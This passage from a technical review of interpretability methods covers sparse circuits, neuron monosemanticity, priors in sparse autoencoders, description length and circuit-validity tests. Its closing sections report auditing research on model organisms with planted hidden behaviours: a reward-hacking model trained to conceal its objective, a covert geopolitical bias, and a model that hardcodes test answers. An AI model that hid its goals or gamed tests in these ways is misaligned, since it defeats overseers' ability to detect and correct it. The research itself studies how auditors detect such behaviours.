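Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets, because two among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. If the model counts this way, it should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When Gao and colleagues made the lists longer, the full, unpruned model started closing nested lists with a single bracket. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Measuring faithfulness on the original task could not have revealed either failure, so these results are strong evidence that the circuit describes what the model does.

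The account of the bracket circuit is still simplified. The team chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and in a few cases merged redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the channels and neurons that the short description leaves out have another 1,217.

Weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

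The evidence that the results carry over to ordinary models is preliminary. Making lists longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models count brackets in a similar way. The team also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate activity between them. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

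These tests show that researchers can use the sparse model to find directions that influence the dense one, but not that the dense model uses an equally small circuit, since many different mechanisms could respond to the same change. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

### Are ordinary neurons already clean?

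Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to serve several unrelated functions. Researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence. If Cammarata is right, auditors may be able to study a model's own neurons and avoid the errors introduced by learning a sparse dictionary.

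Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, bases this on months of studying image and language models. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

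Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most of the apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests at Goodfire. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

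The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Using a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is lenient because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The descriptions also helped agents write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

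The sparsity figure comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 models. For each model, the test measured how many neurons had to stay active per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
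|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the total determines how much an auditor has to read. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the largest model has 62 layers and needs 286,000 neurons, or about 4,600 per layer for every token. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer, but these results give no reason to assume that it will. The Goodfire test also left one MLP block, the shared expert that processes every token, untouched. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

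A small rise in average loss can also hide a large change on rare inputs. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, and pruning raises the loss from 2 to 12 on one token in 10,000. The average rises by 0.001, or 0.05%, far below the 2.9% in the Goodfire test. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Auditors often look for behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions, so these tests would be more useful to them than another average over ordinary text.

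In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron may still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

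Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are evidence against small circuits. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to that fact. If a fact is spread over many interpretable neurons, a search for the smallest sufficient set may leave out most of what the model uses.

SAEs would still have uses even if MLP neurons were free of superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks these neurons probably don't use superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greater. Researchers commonly train SAEs on the residual stream, and every component in a circuit reads from it.

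Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neither objection refutes the measurements, but as Hilton's estimate illustrates, describing neurons one at a time is a long way from explaining how a model produces a behaviour.

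### Benchmarks with planted circuits

The most direct way to test whether a preference for sparse explanations finds the correct circuit is to try it on networks whose circuits are known in advance. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies what each part of the network does, so anyone can check the results of a circuit search against it. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on compiled weights may not work on trained ones.

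InterpBench makes the test more realistic by training small transformers with gradient descent. It assigns each step of a program to a part of a transformer. During training, it swaps that part's activity between two inputs and rewards the network if the output changes as the program's would. It also trains the network so that swapping activity anywhere else has no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and the circuit is still known.

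This last piece of training removes the main difficulty, because a component outside the planted circuit can't act as a backup or cancel part of the signal if changing it has no effect. The two conditions for trusting parsimony therefore hold largely by construction. A good score on InterpBench, such as CircuitLasso's, shows that a method can find a sparse circuit when there is one. Testing a method on InterpBench is like testing parsimony on trees in the Farris zone, where parsimony's bias happens to help.

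Failure on these benchmarks is more informative than success, because a method that cannot find a planted circuit is unlikely to do better in a model with backup components and overlapping mechanisms.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, adds ordinary language models such as GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. The true circuits in these models are unknown, so MIB scores a method by how faithful its circuits are over a range of sizes, from a tiny share of the edges to the whole model. A method that reaches high faithfulness with few edges does well. But the score does not distinguish a small circuit that the model uses from one that only works in isolation. For example, a circuit through the idle backup head in the earlier example would reproduce 93% of the model's score.

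## Can likelihoods, null models or sets of circuits correct the bias?

Likelihood and description length can correct one cause of the bias, a size penalty that stays equally strong however much data there is. Sets of circuits can show that several explanations fit, but not which one is right. Null models are mostly useful for detecting explanations of abilities that a network does not have. None of these methods will rule out a wrong circuit that passes every test a researcher has run, so the choice of interventions matters as much as the statistics.

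### Fitting codes the way Farris fitted ancestors

A sparse autoencoder with the usual penalty has two kinds of unknown. The dictionary $D$ holds the directions, and each input $x_t$ has a code $z_t$, which lists the latents' activations on that input. Training looks for

$$\min_{D}\sum_t \min_{z_t}\Big(\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big).$$

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret this training objective as a probabilistic model in *Priors in Time*. The squared error is a negative log-likelihood if the noise follows a bell curve, and the penalty is the negative log of a prior under which large activations are exponentially rare. Training therefore finds the single most probable code for each input and evaluates the dictionary using those codes.

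Farris's 1973 method did the same with ancestral states. In both cases, every new observation adds unknowns to fit. The match is inexact because an SAE computes its codes with an encoder that has a fixed number of weights, but the objective still scores a dictionary using one code per input.

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, points out that this is not standard practice for models with hidden variables. The usual method maximises the marginal likelihood, which averages over all possible codes:

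$$\max_D\sum_t\log\int p(x_t\mid D,z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) calls this averaging a first step towards a Bayesian treatment, since it still ends with one best dictionary.

A dictionary with a single latent shows what averaging changes. Let the latent's direction have length $c$, and suppose there is no noise, so that $x=cz$. The joint fit pays a penalty of $\lambda|x|/c$, which keeps falling as $c$ grows. It therefore makes the direction longer and the activations smaller without limit. People who train SAEs know this problem and prevent it by fixing the lengths of the directions or penalising the decoder's weights. With averaging, no such patch is necessary. The density of $x$ is

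$$\frac{\lambda}{2c}\,e^{-\lambda|x|/c},$$

and the factor $1/c$ counts against long directions, because they spread their predictions over a wider range. The best length is $\lambda$ times the average size of $x$, and the estimate gets more accurate with more data.

### Averaging with the wrong prior

Averaging does not help if the prior is wrong. Feature absorption is a simple example. In the earlier simulation, "starts with S" is present in 25% of inputs and "short" in 5%, and the absorbed dictionary needs one active latent instead of two to represent "short".

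If every feature has strength 1 and there is no noise, exactly one code reproduces each input under either dictionary. The likelihood then requires no averaging over codes and depends only on their prior probability. Activation rates are fitted to the data. The table gives the negative average log-probability in bits per input, so lower is better.

| Prior on the two latents | Correct dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
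|---|---|---|
| Each is active independently of the other | 1.098 | 1.008 |
| "Short" can be active only if "starts with S" is | 0.992 | impossible |
| Never both active | impossible | 0.992 |

Under the independent prior, the absorbed dictionary's log-likelihood is 0.089 bits per input higher than the correct dictionary's. After 1,000 inputs its likelihood is about $2^{89}$ times as high, so the method is inconsistent even though it meets every requirement of a marginal likelihood. With a prior that allows for the hierarchy, the method selects the correct dictionary. But the prior in the last row fits just as well, and there is no way to choose between the two from recorded activity alone.

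A fixed limit of $k$ active latents also imposes a prior that no more than $k$ features ever occur together. If more do, averaging does not correct the error. A prior with adjustable activation rates would be better here, because the data would determine L0 instead of the researcher's guess. Correlated features would still violate the assumption of independence.

### Tests of variational autoencoders

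Averaging exactly over the codes of a dictionary with thousands of latents is infeasible, but a variational autoencoder can approximate the average. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, which define a distribution over codes. Training draws a code from that distribution, and a Kullback–Leibler term keeps the distribution close to the prior.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined this with the TopK rule on a one-layer language model, using 2,048 latents of which 256 could be active. An ordinary TopK autoencoder explained 90% of the variance in the model's activity, while the variational version explained at most 33%. Removing the Kullback–Leibler term raised this only to 35%, so the sampling noise caused nearly all of the drop.

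The noise interfered with the selection of latents. The strongest excluded latent was typically 0.0001 weaker than the weakest included one, and the noise was at least 80 times that gap. When the team ran the same token through the same trained autoencoder twice, the two sets of selected latents had an overlap of 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random sets.

This is a serious problem for the design but weak evidence against averaging. The prior for every latent was a bell curve centred on zero. That shape does not favour sparse codes, so all the sparsity came from a hard cut-off that noise easily disrupts. A fairer test of averaging would use a prior that gives each latent some probability of being exactly zero. *Representation Learning* mentions an early method with such a prior, spike-and-slab sparse coding.

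In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness in ordinary variational autoencoders. These models fill unneeded latents with noise, and the decoder learns to ignore any latent that is often noisy. The same latents then stay off for every input, whereas an SAE needs to activate different latents for different inputs. The team's model, VAEase, multiplies each sampled activation by one minus its standard deviation. A purely noisy latent has a standard deviation near 1, so the decoder receives almost nothing from it, while an informative latent passes through nearly unchanged.

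Lu and colleagues report that VAEase encodes language-model activity more sparsely than SAEs of equal capacity, and reconstructs it no less accurately. They also prove that its best solutions recover data lying on several low-dimensional surfaces, and that in simple settings it has fewer bad local minima than a comparable SAE. Having fewer bad minima could help training avoid the wrong dictionaries it gets stuck in after starting at too low an L0. But recovering a surface doesn't identify the directions a model uses, because many sets of axes describe the same surface. A sparser code is also not necessarily more accurate, as shown by the hand-built SAE that scored worse than the trained ones.

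### Charging for each edge once

Description length is a related remedy that applies more easily to circuits. To send a colleague the model's answers to a list of prompts you both already have, you could send a circuit for your colleague to run, plus corrections for the prompts it gets wrong. The best circuit is the one that makes the total message shortest.

Take GPT-2 small with about 32,500 candidate edges. Naming $k$ of them takes $\log_2\binom{32{,}500}{k}$ bits. If the circuit is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts, the corrections take

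$$H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits per prompt. The three-edge circuit for the indirect-object task, with its accuracy of 86.7%, then takes about 42 bits plus 0.57 per prompt. Suppose a larger circuit has 987 edges and an accuracy of 99.95%, which is close to the larger standalone circuits that Chen and colleagues found. It takes about 6,370 bits plus 0.006 per prompt. The table adds the 11 edges common to all those circuits, with an assumed accuracy of 90%.

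| Circuit | Bits for the edges | Total, 100 prompts | Total, 10,000 prompts | Total, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 edges | 42 | 99 | 5,698 | 56,603 |
| 11 edges | 140 | 187 | 4,830 | 47,039 |
| 987 edges | 6,371 | 6,372 | 6,434 | 6,992 |

The 987-edge circuit ranks above the three-edge one once there are more than roughly 11,300 prompts. When the 11-edge circuit is included, the three-edge circuit ranks first up to about 1,000 prompts, the 11-edge circuit up to about 13,500, and the 987-edge circuit after that.

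ACDC behaves differently because it weighs its threshold $\tau$, a fixed penalty for each edge, against the average error per prompt. Over $n$ prompts, the total penalty for each edge is therefore $n\tau$, whereas description length penalizes the edge only once. To get the same effect with ACDC, a researcher would have to make $\tau$ inversely proportional to the number of prompts. This would remove the part of the inconsistency that comes from the fixed penalty, as the shrinking penalty in BIC does.

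Scoring circuits by description length would not guarantee a unique answer. Any two circuits of 987 edges take the same number of bits to specify, so if they are equally accurate, they get the same score, however little they overlap.

Description length also doesn't help when none of the prompts expose the error. In the two-pathway network, a circuit with only A makes no mistakes on ordinary prompts, so adding B lengthens the message without correcting anything. Minimizing description length therefore selects the incomplete circuit, however many of these prompts we use.

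### Description length for autoencoders

Using description length to choose a dictionary predates the current work on language models. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) assigned code lengths to the errors, the activations and the dictionary, and used the total to decide how many directions to keep.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs. With $D$ latents in the dictionary, $L_0$ of them active and $B$ bits for each activation, describing one input takes at most about

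$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, because the message has to say which latents are active as well as how strongly. A public SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one ever active. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but that multiplies two terms that its own formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

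The formula shows that minimising L0 alone leads to absurd dictionaries because L0 doesn't account for how much harder it is to specify a latent in a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared settings with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, and the densest learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

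They also analyse a case in which minimising L0 always gives the wrong answer. Two features, A and B, sometimes occur together. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can split them into three latents, for A alone, B alone and both. Splitting always lowers L0, because the combination then needs one active latent instead of two. The table shows the calculation for features that are each present on 20% of inputs, using a separate code for each latent.

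| Share of inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 15% (strongly correlated) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

Description length corrects the error when the features are independent, but gives the same answer as L0 when they are strongly correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as sensible, since a common combination may deserve its own name. For an auditor who wants the features the model really uses, it is the same mistake as in the absorption example, and it happens because the code again treats the latents as independent. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. This shortens the description of hierarchical features and selects the correct dictionary in the absorption example.

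### What a random network can rule out

A null model asks whether a method would have produced an equally good explanation of something that needs no explaining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ its score on random network $b$, then with $N$ random networks the p-value is

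$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{N+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and none of them has to be trained.

The paper's own experiments use probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words themselves, and the random layers preserved it.

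In a third experiment, the team predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of Pythia-160m. Predictions from the later layers did clearly beat the random baseline, so the test does not reject everything.

For circuits, such a comparison would reveal when a search finds a circuit in a network that lacks the ability, as two of the methods Conmy and colleagues tested appeared to do. It would probably not flag the three-edge circuit, because a GPT-2 with random weights is unlikely to contain three edges that do the task so well. The parsimony error is a choice between two mechanisms in the same trained network, and a random network contains neither.

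The paper also proposes milder nulls, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint. These can show when or where an ability arises, but they have the same limitation. A more relevant control would be to build a network with two known pathways and test whether the search returns one or both.

### Testing a circuit against the circuit hypothesis

Shi and colleagues test the circuit itself. They set out three strict requirements:

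- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should carry no information about the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the team has added to it.

They applied these tests to six published circuits, two of which came from programs compiled into transformers.

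| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The hand-found circuits were still much better than random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The team could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

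The independence test is the most relevant to parsimony. In a language model with two sufficient pathways, a circuit that contains only one should fail this test, because the omitted pathway's score would still rise and fall with the full model's. But the complete circuit would fail the minimality test, because removing an edge from only one pathway changes nothing, so no circuit would pass both tests. An auditor could take that as a sign of redundancy, but one who used only the minimality test would wrongly reject the complete circuit. Wang and colleagues' older version of the minimality test avoids this by first removing other parts of the circuit.

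Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence. It means only that the test found no significant violation, and a test with too few prompts will often miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The choice of ablation matters here too. When the ablation replaced signals with those from another prompt, removing all of GPT-2 small did less damage on two tasks than removing only the circuit. This did not happen when it replaced them with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by.

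*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of what it recommends. Software is making comparisons of this general kind easier to run. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a library of 13 circuit-finding algorithms, includes six diagnostics and baselines matched to the circuit.

### Returning every minimal circuit

If many circuits fit a behaviour, a method could report all of them. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the smallest sufficient circuit from a minimal one, which is any sufficient circuit that stops working if any part is removed. A behaviour can have many minimal circuits of different sizes, and a size penalty steers the search to the smallest. The paper proves that a reward that scores each proposal by itself cannot, in general, recover all the minimal circuits, with or without a size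 penalty.

Their method scores proposed circuits in groups. It assumes that adding parts to a sufficient circuit cannot break it, so accepting a circuit means accepting every larger circuit that contains it. Each proposal gets credit only for the circuits that contain it but no other proposal in the group. Copies and larger versions of another proposal therefore get no credit. A smaller version scores higher, because more circuits contain it.

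Tsui and colleagues tested this on logic formulas with a known list of minimal solutions, 18 on average. Their method found 12. An ordinary reinforcement learning method with a size penalty found 1.3, and the best alternatives found about 4.

They then searched the 476 attention heads and MLP blocks of Qwen3-1.7B for circuits that answer multiple-choice questions in ten subjects. The method found about nine circuits per subject. In the three subjects the paper illustrates, the circuits shared few parts.

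| Circuits found | Median size | Components used by at least one | Components used by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

To be accepted, a circuit had to close at least 80% of the gap between a fully ablated model and the intact one. On questions outside the search, the circuits closed only 38% on average, so some of their variety may come from fitting particular prompts. This weakness is not specific to searching for many circuits, since the best method that returns a single circuit closed 42%. The assumption about adding parts can also fail in a real network, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 illustrate, so the team checked only that removing any single component breaks the circuit.

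In the two-pathway network, a method of this kind should return {A} and {B}. It would never return {A, B}, the actual mechanism, because that circuit is not minimal. A reader who sees both answers can tell that either pathway is sufficient, which they could not learn from a single smallest circuit. But they cannot tell which circuit the model uses, because the list would be the same if B were a backup that is idle until A fails. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 would also qualify if the required accuracy were low enough.

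### Counting how often an edge survives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a Bayesian way to report several circuits. A researcher would give each circuit a prior probability, update it with the evidence and report the resulting distribution. If several circuits fit equally well, the probability would stay spread among them. The number of possible circuits makes this hard to do, and the paper describes it as future work.

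The nearest working method, from *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), is simpler. It repeatedly prunes a graph of the influences between a model's features on one prompt, each time with a different combination of thresholds, and scores each edge by the share of runs in which it survives. The edges that survive every run form a consensus circuit, which on two small language models was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the runs.

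Parekh tested the consensus by copying the activity of its nodes from one prompt into another and measuring how far the answer moved towards the first prompt's answer. The consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift that all the nodes could produce, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

Parekh compares the scores to posterior probabilities but says they are not, since they depend on which thresholds the researcher included. The scores also come from one method applied to one graph, so an error in the graph would appear in every run. Keeping only the edges that all the runs share handles redundancy poorly, because if half the runs kept A and half kept B, the consensus would contain neither.

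*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* returns several circuits for a different reason. It groups prompts that the model seems to process similarly, then finds a circuit for each group. This resembles the mixture models that biologists use when different parts of the data evolved under different conditions. Grouping can keep a search from merging two mechanisms into one circuit that describes neither, but it does not change how the search handles redundant parts within a group. The paper treats its groups as hypotheses to test, not as established mechanisms.

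### Making redundant paths visible

Interventions can address both problems, because they can contradict a wrong circuit and distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In the two-pathway network, one extra question ruled out the circuit with only A.

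A backup that stays idle until the main part fails requires a combined test. In the earlier example of a main head and its backup, the effect of removing both exceeds the sum of the separate effects by

$$3-(0.2+0)=2.8,$$

and a large positive value like this indicates that the parts can replace each other.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. The 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B form 113,050 pairs and nearly 18 million triples, and GPT-2 small has more than 500 million pairs of edges.

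A list of circuits can narrow the search. If the list is complete, removing at least one component from every circuit on it should destroy the behaviour. In the first subject in the table above, 7 components appear in all 14 circuits, so removing any one of them disables all 14. If the model still answers correctly, it has a circuit that isn't on the list. Researchers could run this check on any published set of circuits.

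Good interventions are still not enough if the size penalty stays the same as the number of tests grows. Suppose that 1% of the tests on the two-pathway network set B to 1 while the input is 0, and that the circuit with only A is right on all the others. Its error rate is then 1%. A search that adds 0.02 to the error rate for each component will choose the circuit with only A after any number of tests. Under description length, correcting the errors that these interventions expose takes 0.08 bits per test, while the second component is named only once. If naming it takes 15 bits, the complete circuit has the shorter total description after about 190 tests.

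### Does anyone have a credible model?

Interpretability researchers are arguably even worse off than Felsenstein thought biologists were, since nobody has a tested theory of how mechanisms are arranged in trained networks. A likelihood built on an invented model could give false confidence.

The usual SAE objective already matches a definite, testable model, so doing without a likelihood does not avoid the problem. Lubana and colleagues show that, in this model, the codes at different token positions are independent draws from one distribution. If that were true, the number of active features should be about the same at the start of a text as at the end. In the two language models they examined, the estimated number of dimensions in the activity rose steadily with position, and the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance at a given token. *The Independence Prior of SAEs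 Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) raises the same concern about images, where neighbouring patches are related.

Lubana and colleagues then changed the assumption. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts each activity vector from the earlier context, then applies the sparse code only to the remainder. It separated the events in a story and correctly parsed sentences that mislead a reader at first, both of which existing SAEs handled poorly. This shows that researchers can criticise and improve an assumption once they have written it down, although it doesn't prove that the new model is true.

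The argument relies on reading the penalty as a prior. *Representation Learning* notes that Gribonval has questioned whether this reading is necessary, since other probabilistic models are compatible with the same training objective. Someone who uses an SAE only as a convenient summary therefore need not believe that codes are independent, but anyone who claims to have found the features a model really uses does need some assumption of this type.

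Circuits are easier to check than SAEs or evolutionary trees, because a researcher can run the network and observe the result of any test. The description-length example assumed only that the circuit's errors occur at a steady rate. Researchers must still choose how to count edges toward the description length and which prompts and interventions to include. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting such choices so that readers can see what the result depends on.

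Sober's advice to compare trees under several models also applies to circuits. An auditor could measure complexity by counting edges, heads or layers, and check whether the same circuit is preferred each time. Sometimes the results will differ, as with "short" and "starts with S", where two priors favour opposite dictionaries by the same amount. Recording more activity would not settle that case, but Chanin and colleagues' ablation on Gemma-2-2b helped by showing that the model was using the absorbed component.

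## Which audit conclusions does the bias put at risk?

Chanin and colleagues' ablation showed that Gemma-2-2b was using the absorbed component, but it didn't rule out other ways the model could name a word's first letter. Ruling those out requires a complete account of the model, and a method that favors explanations with few parts tends to leave parts out. The bias therefore puts claims that something is absent at greater risk than claims that something is present.

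### Three claims about one behaviour

One of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted in their test models is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An auditor of such a model could make three claims:

- Presence: a particular mechanism in the model produces the preference.
- Exclusion: nothing else in the model produces it.
- Repair: a change to the model has removed it.

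The claim that a mechanism is present needs the least evidence. If switching off a few heads in the intact model weakens the preference being audited, those heads contribute to it. The auditor may have missed 20 others, which would make the mechanism look simpler than it is, but the claim would still hold. The evidence is much weaker if the auditor has only run the circuit in isolation. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 and the idle backup head can each do their task alone, although the intact model does not seem to rely on them.

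An exclusion claim covers every route and every input, so one counterexample refutes it. Where a model has redundant pathways, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit leaves out all but one of them. A repair claim then inherits the error. If the routes $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are each sufficient for the behaviour, deleting a set of parts $K$ removes it only if

$$K\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i .$$

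An auditor who knows only about $R_1$ can check only the first of these conditions.

Mixed latents can cause errors in all three claims. Let $a$ be the feature for the preference and $b$ an unrelated feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. Suppose the SAE has learned a latent with direction $w=(a+\tfrac12b)/\sqrt{1.25}$, and that the latent's activation is simply the amount of $w$ in the model's activity. An input containing only $b$ then activates the latent half as strongly as one containing only $a$, so the auditor may report the preference where there is none. If the auditor tries to repair the model by deleting everything along $w$, an input that contained only $a$ is left with

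$$a-(a\cdot w)\,w=0.2\,a-0.4\,b .$$

A fifth of the feature survives, and the edit has added a negative amount of something unrelated.

Absorption can make a repair look complete when it isn't. In the earlier simulation, the general "starts with S" latent stayed off for "short", so deleting that latent would miss a fifth of the cases. The repair would still look perfect on a test set without "short".

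### Searching for a planted behaviour

Most tests of audit tools check whether auditors can detect a hidden behaviour that is present. Researchers train a model organism, which is a model with a known hidden behaviour, and don't tell the auditors what the behaviour is. In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the behaviour was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the behaviour.

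*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists extracting a hidden goal among the discoveries that SAEs have helped with. But Marks and colleagues also used methods that don't require access to the model's internals, such as having it write the user's next message or continue raw text outside the chat format. Teams in their auditing game were looking for an objective that really existed. An SAE with many wrong latents could still help them find it, as long as one latent gave them a useful clue.

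Human auditors cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so newer tests use AI agents. AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to disclose it, again in two ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

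The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many openings for the target model to continue and needed no access to internal activity. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. None of the 13 tool configurations included a circuit search.

SAEs did help in one case, with models that were sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. In one version, the agent found this bias in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. The latents pointed to AI governance, and the agent asked about it until the bias showed. Other tools did better, with up to 15 successes. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions after seeing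 them. It failed to form the right hypothesis, and a more accurate SAE might not have fixed that.

The SAE tool was also biased towards tidy explanations. It listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, and another model discarded the positions where these had no common theme, treating them as probable noise. Sheshadri and colleagues needed some filter because the raw lists were too long for the agent to use, but this one could remove evidence of a hidden behaviour that activates alongside unrelated latents.

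An audit's success also depends on the model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audits clinical models with planted gender or race biases. Auditors without internal access found the bias more often in models that stated it more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A tool that does well on such models may therefore do worse on a model that doesn't state its reasoning.

### Reading the model's own neurons

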